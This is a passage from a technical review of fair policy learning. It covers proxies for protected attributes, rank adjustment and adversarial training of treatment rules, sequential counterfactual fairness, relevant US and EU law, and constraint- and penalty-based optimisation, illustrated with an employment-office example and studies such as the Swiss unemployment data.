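Much of the disagreement is about how much the decision-maker is responsible for. An employer or a lender is usually answerable for its own conduct, and the law may forbid it to treat groups differently. Frauen and colleagues see action fairness as the natural choice in these cases. It also suits goods that people value as opportunities, however they use them. Hospitals have a stronger reason to consider expected gain, because an operation is valuable only for its effect, so equal treatment at equal gain is a sensible default for them.

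Governments have wider duties. If a ministry hands out scholarships, training or free health insurance to help groups that have historically lost out, equal treatment rates would defeat the purpose, so the ministry will look at gains or final outcomes. Equal gains suits a ministry that wants to be impartial between groups from now on, while one that regards the existing gap as an injustice has reason to choose equal outcomes or max-min fairness. Max-min fairness is safer than equal outcomes because it never withholds a benefit from one group unless doing so helps another.

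Principal fairness is most useful for judging decisions after the fact, such as checking whether a court system's judges detain similar people at similar rates. Causal notions appeal to those who think a disparity is wrong only if it has the wrong kind of cause, a view common in everyday arguments about discrimination. These notions are practical only where the causes are reasonably well understood.

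The choice also depends on what an institution can measure. It can calculate treatment rates from a simple count and observe final outcomes once the programme has run. Gains cannot be observed directly, so the institution would need a comparison group or a model to know whether it had equalised them.

Institutions often want several of these things at once. Mashiat and colleagues note that US federal homelessness policy explicitly aims to serve the most vulnerable, while officials measure the services' effectiveness by how many of the people served become homeless again.

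## Is it enough to hide the protected attribute, and what works better?

A rule can treat one group much more often than another even when the protected attribute is hidden from it to prevent discrimination, because some permitted characteristics are proxies, meaning they carry information about that attribute. Such a blind rule does treat people with the same permitted characteristics equally.

### Proxies

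In the employment office, a person's type is a proxy for their group because 75% of the high types belong to A, compared with 50% of the low types. The best unconstrained rule uses only the type, so it is already blind to group, and it assigns training to 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

Now suppose that the office must treat both groups at the same rate and still may not use the group. If it trains high types with probability $p$ and low types with probability $q$, the treatment rates are

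$$\text{A: } 0.5p + 0.5q, \qquad \text{B: } 0.25p + 0.75q.$$

The two groups' treatment rates differ by $0.25(p-q)$, which is zero only if high and low types have the same chance of a place. If the office must equalize the rates with a blind rule, it can therefore do no better than a lottery for the 400 places, which yields 84 extra jobs. If the rule may use the group, the office can equalize the rates and get 114 extra jobs, with more for both groups than under the lottery. Narrowing the gap without closing it also loses fewer jobs when the rule may use the group, 0.24 per percentage point compared with 1.44 under a blind rule.

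Hiding the attribute can even create a disparity. Suppose the office had 500 places. A rule that may use the group would train all 400 high types and then 100 low types from B, who gain more than the low types in A. This trains half of each group and yields 140 jobs. A blind rule can't use group membership, which is the only information that distinguishes the low types, so it fills the last 100 places by lottery among all 600. It trains 58% of A and 37.5% of B, and yields only 135 jobs.

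### Ranking people within their own group

Bearth and colleagues remove information about the group from the permitted characteristics before they learn a rule, by replacing each characteristic with the person's rank within their own group. Someone who earned more than 60% of the people in their group gets the value 0.6, even if that takes 50,000 francs in one group and 35,000 in another. Within each group the ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, so any cut-off leaves the same share of every group above it.

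The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how well each treatment would work for each person, using all the recorded characteristics, including the protected attribute.
2. Replace each characteristic $x$ that the rule may use with the rank $F_s(x)$, the share of the person's group $s$ whose value is $x$ or lower.
3. Learn a decision tree from the ranks, in the usual way.
4. Translate every cut-off $p$ in the tree back into the original units, separately for each group: $x_s = F_s^{-1}(p)$.

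The last step makes the rule easier to use. A caseworker can do little with "rank above 0.6", but can easily apply "earned more than 35,000 francs". The result is a separate tree for each group, with the same questions but different cut-offs.

When a characteristic has few possible values, many people tie, and the method spreads them at random over the ranks they share. In group A of the employment office, the low types occupy the ranks from 0 to 0.5 and the high types those from 0.5 to 1. In group B, the boundary is at 0.75. With places for 40% of the job-seekers, the best rule based on ranks trains everyone above 0.6. That includes 80% of the high types in A, and all of the high types and 20% of the low types in B. The office thus trains 240 people in A and 160 in B. This is also the best rule with equal treatment rates, and it gets 114 jobs. An explicit constraint on treatment rates leads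 to group-specific cut-offs of the same kind.

This rule is no longer blind to the protected attribute. A high type in B is guaranteed a place, while a high type in A has to enter a lottery, which breaks the principle that people with the same record should get the same treatment.

The method also loses its guarantee with more than one characteristic, because it makes each characteristic independent of the group, but the combination can still reveal group membership. Suppose a rule uses age and past earnings, and older people earn more in one group and less in the other. After the adjustment, half of each group ranks above 0.5 on age and half ranks above 0.5 on earnings. But a decision tree that assigns training to people who rank above 0.5 on both could assign it to half of the first group and nobody in the second.

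Bearth and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work by Johndrow and Lum that works in principle. It adjusts age first, then ranks each person's earnings only among members of their group who are the same age. But each further characteristic splits the data more finely, so the necessary distributions soon become very hard to estimate without strong assumptions. Bearth and colleagues therefore adjust each characteristic separately, then check how much dependence remains.

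### The Swiss results

Their data cover 64,262 people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The possible treatments are vocational, computer and language courses, employment programmes, help with job search, and no programme. The outcome is the number of months in work during the 31 months after the programme began. The protected attributes are sex and nationality (Swiss or foreign), which together define four groups. The trees sort people by up to three questions, about age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree.

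Bearth and colleagues measure unfairness by Cramér's V, which is 0 when group and treatment are independent and 1 when they are perfectly associated. For comparison, the unconstrained rule in the employment office has a V of 0.25. They calculated the figures below for people whose records they had not used to learn the rules.

| Rule | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
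| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Black box: best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black box with estimates adjusted for group | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree that may use sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Blind tree | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree learned from ranks, with cut-offs translated back | 17.88 | 0.087 |

Hiding sex and nationality from the tree removed less than half of the association, while the rank adjustment removed about four-fifths. The remaining association is still statistically detectable and slightly larger than the one in the caseworkers' decisions. When Bearth and colleagues adjusted only the estimated benefits of the programmes, not the characteristics, V barely fell, to 0.248, because the tree could still divide people by unadjusted age, earnings and education.

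The black box has a much lower V than the tree that is allowed to use the same information, probably because the black box can use dozens of characteristics. A tree with only three questions can only make crude distinctions, and sex and nationality are convenient ones. The tree's simplicity makes it easier to inspect, but it also increased the disparity here.

The fairness adjustment made almost no difference to the result, mainly because personalising assignment to these programmes added little in the first place. An office that sent everyone on a computer course would treat all groups identically and achieve 17.87 months. The best tree improves on this by 0.04 months (about a day) and the black box by 0.30 months (about nine days). Most of the apparent improvement over the caseworkers comes from sending everyone on a course, and only a small part from choosing the right course for each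 person.

These rules do not account for the number of places on the courses. The caseworkers sent 1.4% of people on computer courses and assigned three-quarters to no programme, while every learned rule sends at least 62% on computer courses. With a realistic number of places, the office could not give everyone the same course and would have to choose among people who would all benefit. Fairness constraints might then reduce the overall benefit noticeably more. In the running example, where places are short, requiring equal treatment rates reduces the number of extra jobs by 5%.

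The average can also stay the same while some people gain and others lose. For 90% of people, the fairest tree (which used both adjusted ranks and adjusted benefits) made no difference on average compared with the blind tree. About 5% lost between one and two months of work, and another 5% gained as much. Both groups were older than the rest, had earned less and were less likely to have a degree, so the adjustment mostly moved benefits among people with weak prospects.

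When Bearth and colleagues measured employment only in the second year after the programme began, hiding sex and nationality increased the disparity, with V at 0.263 for the tree that could use them and 0.379 for the blind tree. For the last twelve months of the data, the figures were 0.252 and 0.354. Bearth and colleagues call this seemingly paradoxical and attribute it to proxies. As in the example of the employment office with 500 places, a rule that may use the group can sometimes offset a disparity that the other characteristics produce. The rank adjustment reduced V to below 0.03 for both periods.

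### Training against a second network

Rank adjustment suits rules with a few cut-offs, but for neural networks researchers use adversarial training. A neural network converts a person's characteristics into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and calculates its output from that list. If nobody can work out a person's group from the representation, no decision based on it can depend on the group. Adversarial training tries to achieve this by training a second network, the adversary, to predict the group from the representation.

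FairPol, the method of Frauen and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, one network turns the permitted characteristics into a representation, and two others use it to predict the outcome and the group. Training alternates between improving the group network's predictions and changing the representation so that this network's best prediction becomes an even guess between the groups, while the outcome network can still predict the outcome. A weight in the objective determines how much accuracy about the outcome to give up for less information about the group. In the second stage, FairPol fixes the representation and learns a treatment rule from it.

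FairPol uses the protected attribute during training, but the finished rule takes only permitted characteristics as inputs. The rule is therefore blind to the group, and ideally its decisions are also independent of the group. Those two requirements together forced the employment office to hold a lottery. Half of A and a quarter of B are high types, so a representation that distinguished between the types would reveal something about the group. FairPol would have to erase the distinction, and everyone would get the same chance of a place. The method can do better only when people have several characteristics and some useful part of them is unrelated to the group.

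In a simulation with 3,000 loan applicants, the best unrestricted rule achieved an average outcome of 1.24, and the best rule that was both blind and independent of the group achieved 1.03. FairPol reached 1.01 or 1.02, depending on the estimator, which is close to the best possible under its constraint. Almost all of the loss from that constraint fell on the worse-off group, whose average outcome dropped from 0.74 to about 0.02, while the other group's stayed close to 1.46.

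Frauen and colleagues also used data from Oregon, which in 2008 offered public health insurance to about 30,000 uninsured low-income adults. They wanted a rule for deciding who should get insurance that would reduce medical costs without depending on gender. FairPol lowered the correlation between gender and the rule's recommendations from 0.129 to 0.015. The estimated value of the rule fell from 0.137 to 0.130, a difference not much larger than the reported uncertainty of about 0.005.

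Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, extend the approach to choices among more than two treatments and combine the two stages into one. Their network learns the rule and the representation at the same time, by solving

$$\min_{\text{rule}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_{\text{rule}} + \alpha L_{\text{cov}} - \beta L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is small when the rule chooses treatments that led to good outcomes in the data. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error in predicting the group. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce this error and the rule to increase it. Chen and colleagues prove that at the optimum the representation has the same distribution in both groups, so the treatments are independent of the group.

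Training may never reach that optimum, because two networks that keep adjusting to each other can fail to converge. The middle term is included for this reason. It is the squared covariance between the group and the scores from which the network picks a treatment. Making it small brings the groups' average scores closer together. It doesn't reduce other differences, such as one group's scores being more spread out, but it is stable. On one dataset, strengthening the covariance penalty steadily lowered the disparity, while strengthening the adversary helped only up to a point, after which the disparity generally got worse.

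The adversary in FairITR is also a simple linear model, and the fact that a simple model cannot predict the group does not prove that the information has gone. It is more informative to compare how often the finished rule gives each treatment to each group in new data. Chen and colleagues do this with the measure

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|P(\text{treatment } k \mid S=1) - P(\text{treatment } k \mid S=0)\big|,$$

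which runs from 0 to 1. With only two options, such as training and no training, it is simply the gap in treatment rates, so the unconstrained rule in the employment office scores 0.25.

They compared methods on three datasets. The first covers 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the heart on the first day. The protected attribute is whether they had private insurance. The second is from an experiment that assigned each of 64,000 customers to one of three email marketing strategies, and the attribute is whether they had recently bought women's merchandise. The third is a trial with 19,435 stroke patients who received aspirin, heparin, both or neither, and the attribute is whether they lived in one of the 30 richest countries. Some of these attributes are not protected by law and are stand-ins for testing the methods.

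The table gives the disparity $\Delta$. For the four conventional methods, the first number is for a rule that may use the attribute and the second is for a blind rule.

| Method | Heart catheter | Emails | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 0.100 → 0.086 | 0.327 → 0.277 | 0.067 → 0.044 |
| Outcome-weighted learning | 0.046 → 0.072 | 0.441 → 0.419 | 0.187 → 0.052 |
| Margin-based learning | 0.099 → 0.108 | 0.498 → 0.478 | 0.224 → 0.076 |
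| Unified framework (UF-ITR) | 0.046 → 0.045 | 0.169 → 0.212 | 0.119 → 0.066 |
| FairPol (adapted) | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| FairITR | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.037 |

Hiding the attribute increased the disparity in three of the twelve comparisons, for two methods on the heart-catheter data and one on the email data. Most of these increases are small relative to their standard errors. The rise from 0.046 to 0.072 stands out slightly, but it could also be due to chance. The Swiss reversals are stronger evidence that hiding an attribute can backfire.

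Hiding the protected attribute removed between a third and three-quarters of the disparity on the stroke data, but very little on the emails, presumably because the other purchase records still revealed who had bought women's merchandise. Knowing that a rule doesn't use the protected attribute is therefore not enough to tell whether it treats groups at similar rates. The two adversarial methods kept the disparity below 0.06 on all three datasets.

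Welfare again fell only slightly. On the emails, between 18.2% and 18.4% of customers visited the website under every rule, so the choice of rule made little difference. On the stroke data, FairITR had the highest estimated value of all the methods. A constraint cannot improve the best attainable rule, so this must reflect a better learning method or luck. A better way to measure the effect of the fairness constraints is to remove the adversary and the covariance penalty from FairITR and leave the rest unchanged. When Chen and colleagues did this on both datasets, the value rose by less than 1%.

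The choice between rank adjustments and adversarial methods depends partly on who has to understand the rule. A job-seeker can read a tree with translated cut-offs and see why they got one course instead of another. FairPol and FairITR offer no such explanation, but they can reduce dependence that comes from combinations of characteristics, which separate rank adjustments miss.

### Repeated decisions

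Many treatments involve a series of decisions, and the protected attribute can influence the data at every step. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, study PowerED, a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a learned rule used the patient's reports to choose between a short recorded call, a longer one and a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. The rule was meant to direct the counsellors' scarce time to the patients it would help most.

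Reported pain is an unreliable input for such a rule. Wang and colleagues cite research that Hispanic Americans are more sensitive to pain but, for cultural reasons, often report fewer pain conditions. A blind rule could treat the lower reports as accurate and give Hispanic patients fewer conversations with a counsellor. Those decisions would affect the pain that patients report in the following weeks, and therefore later decisions too.

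The paper's criterion is a version of counterfactual fairness. In every week, the patient must have the same chance of each treatment as they would have had in the other group, given the treatments they have actually received so far. Because the criterion takes past treatments as given, the rule doesn't make up for unfair treatment in earlier weeks. Wang and colleagues also consider a stricter definition that would require such a correction but would reduce welfare further.

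Suppose a patient reports a pain level of 5, and the average is 4 in her group and 6 in the other group. She is one point above her group's average, so the method estimates that she would have reported 7 in the other group. The rule then bases its decision on both numbers, 5 and 7. If she had belonged to the other group and reported 7, the same calculation would have produced the same pair, so the decision would have been the same.

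With repeated decisions, a comparison with the group average is no longer enough, because this week's pain also depends on last week's pain and treatment. Write $s_t$ for the patient's report in week $t$, $a_t$ for the treatment, $z$ for the patient's group and $z'$ for the other one. A model $\hat\mu$ predicts each report from the previous week. The estimate of what the patient would have reported in the other group is

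$$\hat s_t(z') = s_t - \hat\mu(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, z) + \hat\mu(\hat s_{t-1}(z'), a_{t-1}, z').$$

The first two terms give the difference between the patient's report and the model's prediction. The method adds this difference to the prediction for the patient's counterpart in the other group, who had the same treatment last week. Since that prediction requires the counterpart's previous report, the calculation has to go week by week from the first.

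All this depends on the assumption that a patient would deviate from the prediction by the same amount in either group. If people in one group understate severe pain more than mild pain, the assumption fails and the estimates are wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be restrictive in practice.

The table shows, for each of four attributes, the estimated share of decisions that would change if the patient had belonged to another group. The estimates come from applying the method to the records of 207 patients.

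| Rule | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May use the attribute | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Blind | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The rule that could use the attributes tended to favour patients who were younger, better educated, male or non-Hispanic. Compared with this rule, Wang and colleagues' method greatly improved fair access to counsellors, as they conclude, but most of the improvement came from hiding the attribute. The adjustment added small further gains, which for age, sex and ethnicity were about as large as the standard errors or smaller. In simulations where the attribute had a stronger effect on the reports, the blind rule became less fair and the adjusted rule had a clear advantage.

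Unlike treatment rates, the estimates also depend on a model. Nobody can observe what a patient would have reported in another group, so the researchers trained a second model on the same small dataset to simulate it. It is also hard to tell from the data how much fairness reduces a rule's effectiveness, if at all, because all three rules scored about 57 on the measure of reduced opioid risk, while choosing treatments at random scored between 56.5 and 56.7.

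### What the law allows

The methods differ in when they need the protected attribute. FairPol needs it only in training, like Athey and Wager's tree for the GAIN programme. The rank-adjusted trees, FairITR and the sequential method need each new person's group to assign a treatment, and the law forbids that in some places.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. An employer can defend such a policy by showing that the business needs it. If A and B were racial groups, the blind rule that trains half of A and a quarter of B would raise a question of disparate impact. The rule that equalises the rates by giving high types in B a better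 chance than high types in A would raise a question of disparate treatment.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In 2023 the Supreme Court relied on it, and on the Constitution, to strike down the use of race in university admissions. Title VII of the same act, which covers employment, applies even more closely to the methods described here. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or using different cut-offs for different groups, which rules out ranking applicants within their own group.

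Federal enforcement against disparate impact, by contrast, has largely stopped. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact liability in 1971 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). In April 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate this liability as far as possible. The order directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that rely on the theory (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025).

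The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations through a final rule in force since 10 December 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, note that the Justice Department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims. Private parties cannot easily pursue them instead, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that they have no right to sue under these regulations.

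Disparate impact is still part of American law. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, so neither an executive order nor an agency rule can repeal it. Many states have similar laws. But an employment office that depends on federal money now faces less risk from the disparity that a race-blind rule leaves than from using race to remove it.

Such an office may still have reason to measure the disparity. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the attorney general's July 2025 guidance recommended that recipients of federal money examine the racial impact of neutral criteria, which is hard to reconcile with the new rule. To follow that guidance, the office would have to keep records of race, even if its assignment rule never uses them.

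The European Union's general data protection rules restrict the processing of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, which can make it difficult to find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority. However, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those used to decide who is admitted to vocational training.

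The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are insufficient for the purpose. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass them on, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list of especially sensitive data, so an office that wants to compare women with men doesn't need the exception.

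The exception would let the employment office process data to discover that its blind rule assigns training to one ethnic group half as often as another, and to test whether a different choice of permitted characteristics would reduce the gap. It does not itself permit the office to treat people differently. EU equality law generally regards separate cut-offs for each ethnic group as direct discrimination, unless they fall under a narrow exception such as the one for positive action.

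## How are limits on disparities built into the optimisation?

Rank adjustment and adversarial training remove information about the group. An institution can instead keep all the information and write the largest disparity it will accept into the problem that determines the rule. Suppose the employment office can train a share $c$ of job-seekers and will let group A's treatment rate exceed group B's by at most $\delta$. It then has to solve

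$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\pi\,\tau] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\pi] \le c \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[\pi \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[\pi \mid B] \le \delta.$$

A general version would also limit B's lead over A, but that limit would make no difference here.

### A price for each limit

The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace each limit with a price, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Let $\nu$ be the price of a training place and $\lambda$ the price of disparity. The office then maximises

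$$\mathbb{E}[\pi\,\tau] - \nu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi] - c\big) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[\pi \mid B] - \delta\big).$$

Write $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.4$ for the groups' shares of the job-seekers. Training a member of A widens the gap, which costs $\lambda/p_A$, and training a member of B narrows it, which earns $\lambda/p_B$. The office should train everyone whose gain exceeds the net price, so the rule is

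$$\text{A: train if } \tau > \nu + \frac{\lambda}{p_A}, \qquad \text{B: train if } \tau > \nu - \frac{\lambda}{p_B}.$$

A limit on treatment rates therefore shifts each group's threshold, up for A and down for B.

If the office requires equal rates ($\delta = 0$), it trains 240 of the 300 high types in A and 60 of the 300 low types in B. It can train just some of the people of a type only if that type is exactly at the threshold, so the thresholds are 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Solving the two equations gives $\nu = 0.26$ and $\lambda = 0.024$. Across 1,000 job-seekers, each percentage point of permitted gap adds 0.24 jobs, so closing the 25-point gap means 6 fewer jobs.

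In this example, narrowing the gap by a given amount always loses the same total benefit, because the office always moves places from high types in A to low types in B. With more types, it would start with the swaps that lose the least benefit, and the loss from each further swap would rise as the gap narrowed.

The same calculation gives $\lambda = 0.144$ for a blind rule, which can equalise the rates only by a lottery. The multiplier is six times as large because a blind rule has to apply the same disparity penalty to everyone of the same type, whichever group they belong to.

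A limit on the gap in average gains works differently. Each person's effect on that gap is proportional to their own gain, so the conditions become

$$\text{A: } \tau\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{p_A}\right) > \nu, \qquad \text{B: } \tau\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{p_B}\right) > \nu.$$

The limit rescales gains instead of shifting thresholds by a fixed amount. Requiring equal gains in the example gives $\lambda = 0.10$ and $\nu = 0.25$, so the office counts a job in A as 0.83 of a job and a job in B as 1.25. Narrowing the gap in gains by one percentage point now means one fewer job overall, so closing the original gap of 7.5 points means 7.5 fewer jobs. The same values apply to a limit on final job rates, because the job rates without training don't depend on the rule. Closing the 27.5-point gap in final job rates means 27.5 fewer jobs.

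The thresholds are again 0.30 and 0.20, but only because the example has so few kinds of people. A limit on treatment rates gives every member of B the same bonus, 0.06 here, whatever they gain. If the bonus is large enough, the office will train people who gain nothing or even lose, like the native speakers in the language class. Rescaling gives no bonus to someone who gains nothing, but if $\lambda$ exceeds $p_A$, the weight on A's gains turns negative and the rule does best by making members of A worse off. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, warn against such negative weights and put an upper bound on the multipliers.

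### Finding the prices from data

An office working from records knows neither the gains from treatment nor how heavily to penalise disparity. Guo and colleagues' algorithm finds the penalties by repeated adjustment. It estimates each group's average outcome under the current rule, using a doubly robust estimator. If the gap between groups exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises the penalty on disparity, which gives the worse-off group's outcomes more weight. If the gap is within the limit, it lowers the penalty. It then changes the rule to increase the reweighted total of outcomes and repeats the process.

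Guo and colleagues tested a fairness limit on a rule that chooses among 12 times for sending messages that remind patients to collect prescriptions. In the 320,120 records they used, 73% of women and 69% of men responded. A rule without the limit raised the estimated rates to 80% and 73%, but widened the gap from 4 to 7 points. With the limit, the estimated rates were 79% for women and 75% for men, one point lower and two points higher than without it. The estimates rely on treating the original sending times as if they were random, when messages had gone out as soon as each prescription was ready.

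### Constraining the estimated gains first

Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, impose the limit one step earlier. They estimate gains under a fairness constraint and then form the rule in the ordinary way, by treating people whose estimated gain is positive. Their estimate $f$ is a weighted sum of chosen functions of a person's characteristics, and it solves

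$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y(1) - Y(0) - f)^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|\mathbb{E}[f \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid B]\big| \le \delta.$$

Doubly robust scores replace the unobservable difference $Y(1)-Y(0)$. The analyst can add constraints of the same form, such as requiring average estimated gains to match among people who benefit from treatment. Standard software solves the problem quickly because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear.

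Fair estimates do not always produce a fair rule, as Kim and Zubizarreta acknowledge. Suppose that estimated gains average −0.01 in one group and 0.01 in the other, with almost no variation within either. The gap between these averages is within a tolerance of 0.02, yet the rule treats nearly everyone in the second group and almost no one in the first.

In the employment office example, equalising the two groups' average estimated gains would not change who gets a place. The average gain is 0.20 in A and 0.225 in B. To equalise the averages with the least squared error, the method would add 0.01 to every estimate in A and subtract 0.015 from every estimate in B. The high types would then have estimated gains of 0.31 in A and 0.285 in B, and the low types 0.11 and 0.185. The 400 places would still go to the 400 high types, who make up half of A and a quarter of B. If anything, the constraint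 works against B, because B's average gain is higher even though its members get fewer places.

Kim and Zubizarreta also bound the welfare that the constrained method can lose compared with the best unconstrained rule:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (\text{model error})^{1+\alpha} + (\text{estimation error})^{1+\alpha} + (\text{fairness term})^{1+\alpha}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The exponent $\alpha$ is larger when few people have gains close to zero, where a small error can change the decision. Model error arises if the chosen functions cannot describe the true gains. Estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. The fairness term grows with the multipliers of the constraints and does not shrink with more data. It is zero if the constraints do not change the estimates.

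This is an upper limit on the loss, so an institution can't use it to predict how much it will actually lose by imposing fairness. In the employment office, the constraint changes the estimates, which makes the fairness term positive, but no jobs are lost. Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation gives a better idea of the trade-off: the first reductions in disparity hardly reduced welfare, but the losses from further reductions grew rapidly.

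Kim and Zubizarreta also tried the method on 5,188 defendants in the COMPAS data, looking for the release rule with the lowest risk of rearrest. The constraint cut the racial disparity in decisions from 0.32 to 0.09 but raised the estimated risk from 0.27 to 0.34. That is an increase of about a quarter, though they call the impact small.

### Penalties instead of limits

A limit can be impossible to meet. With fewer than 350 places, for instance, the employment office cannot equalise final job rates at all. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2026), in *Regularizing fairness in optimal policy learning with distributional targets*, therefore subtract a penalty for unfairness, so that there is always a best rule. Their objective is

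$$(1-\lambda)\,T(F_\pi) - \lambda\,\max_s S(F_{\pi,s}, F_\pi),$$

where $F_\pi$ is the distribution of outcomes that the rule produces in the whole population and $F_{\pi,s}$ is the distribution in group $s$. The decision-maker chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

$T$ measures how good the overall distribution is. It can be the average, the median, or a measure of welfare that falls as inequality rises. $S$ measures how far a group's distribution departs from the overall one, for example by the largest vertical distance between their cumulative curves. A one-sided version counts only departures in which more of the group falls below some outcome level, so a group that does better than average incurs no penalty. This flexibility is the method's main advantage, because two groups with the same average income can have very different poverty rates. Frauen and colleagues use a simpler penalty on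 differences in average outcomes when they extend FairPol to outcome fairness.

A particular $\lambda$ can be hard to justify. Kock and Preinerstorfer suggest that the decision-maker set a maximum acceptable welfare loss, then choose the largest $\lambda$ whose estimated loss stays within that limit.

Kock and Preinerstorfer consider blind rules, so the employment office can only decide how to divide the places between high and low types. If all the places go to high types, the overall job rate is 54% and group B's rate is 16.5 points away from it. If they all go to low types, the overall rate is 48% and the distance is 8 points. Training only high types maximises the penalised objective when $\lambda$ is below about 0.41. Above that value, training only low types does, which cuts the number of extra jobs from 120 to 60. Mixed rules are optimal only where the two extremes tie. An office willing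 to give up at most 30 jobs therefore could not raise $\lambda$ past that point, and would leave the disparity unchanged. With a limit on the disparity instead of a penalty, it could give up 30 jobs to narrow the gap in job rates from 27.5 to about 20 points.

More varied populations have more steps between the extremes, so the jumps are smaller.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes together

Bian and colleagues want people with the same record to have both the same chance of treatment and the same expected outcome, whatever their group. Whether this is possible depends on the groups' outcomes with and without treatment. For people with a given record, let $d_0$ be the difference between the groups' expected outcomes without treatment, and $d_1$ the difference with treatment. If everyone with that record has the same chance $p$ of treatment, the difference in outcomes under the rule is

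$$(1-p)\,d_0 + p\,d_1.$$

This can be zero for some $p$ between 0 and 1 only if $d_0$ and $d_1$ have opposite signs or one of them is zero. Unless both are zero, the only solution is then $p = d_0/(d_0-d_1)$. If A led by 10 points without training and B led by 5 points with it, the office would have to train two-thirds of each group. In the running example, A leads with or without training, for both types, so no rule can satisfy both requirements.

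Equal outcomes alone are easier to achieve, since the office may then treat the groups differently. They require that, for every record, the range of possible outcomes in one group overlaps the range in the other. High types have a job rate between 50% and 80% in A and between 30% and 60% in B. For low types the ranges are 50% to 60% and 30% to 50%, which meet only at 50%, so the office must train all the low types in B and none in A. The remaining 100 places go to 25 high types in A and 75 in B, which gives each type the same job rate in both groups. The rule produces 90 extra jobs, but it trains 8% of the high types in A and 75% of those in B.

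When no rule satisfies both requirements, Bian and colleagues score each rule for unequal treatment ($\Delta_1$) and unequal outcomes ($\Delta_2$). Each score is the average squared difference between the groups among people with the same record. A rule belongs to the "Pareto fairness set" if no other rule is at least as fair by both scores and fairer by one. They choose the rule with the highest value from this set. A rule that is slightly less fair than another by both scores is therefore excluded in principle, even if it creates far more jobs.

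The obvious way to find the set is to minimise a weighted sum, $\alpha\Delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\Delta_2$, for many weights $\alpha$. But this can miss some of its members. Suppose there are three permitted rules:

| Rule | Unequal treatment | Unequal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Even treatment | 0 | 0.8 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Even outcomes | 1 | 0.2 |

None of the three rules is at least as fair as another on both scores, so all three belong to the set. But the compromise is not the best rule at any weight. At $\alpha = 0.375$ the two extreme rules both score 0.50 and the compromise scores a worse 0.56, and at any other weight at least one of the extremes beats it. On a graph of the scores, the compromise lies above the straight line between the extremes, and minimising a weighted sum can only find points on or below that line. Bian and colleagues give a similar example.

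Their alternative, known as Tchebycheff scalarisation, minimises the larger of the two weighted scores, $\max\{\alpha\Delta_1, (1-\alpha)\Delta_2\}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the three rules score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so the compromise wins. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a grid of weights $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. For each weight, find the smallest possible value of the larger weighted score.
3. Among the rules that come within a small slack of that value, find the smallest total $\Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. This removes rules that tie on the larger score but are needlessly unfair on the other.
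4. Among the rules that come within the slack on both counts, take the one with the highest estimated value.
5. Compare the winners across all the weights and keep the most valuable.

The slack allows for sampling error, which could otherwise exclude rules that really belong to the set.

The advantage over weighted sums exists only if the permitted class excludes some mixtures of its rules, as a class of yes-or-no eligibility scores does. If the office could choose between the even-treatment and even-outcomes rules by tossing a coin for each person, the mixture would score at most 0.5 on both measures and so be fairer than the compromise.

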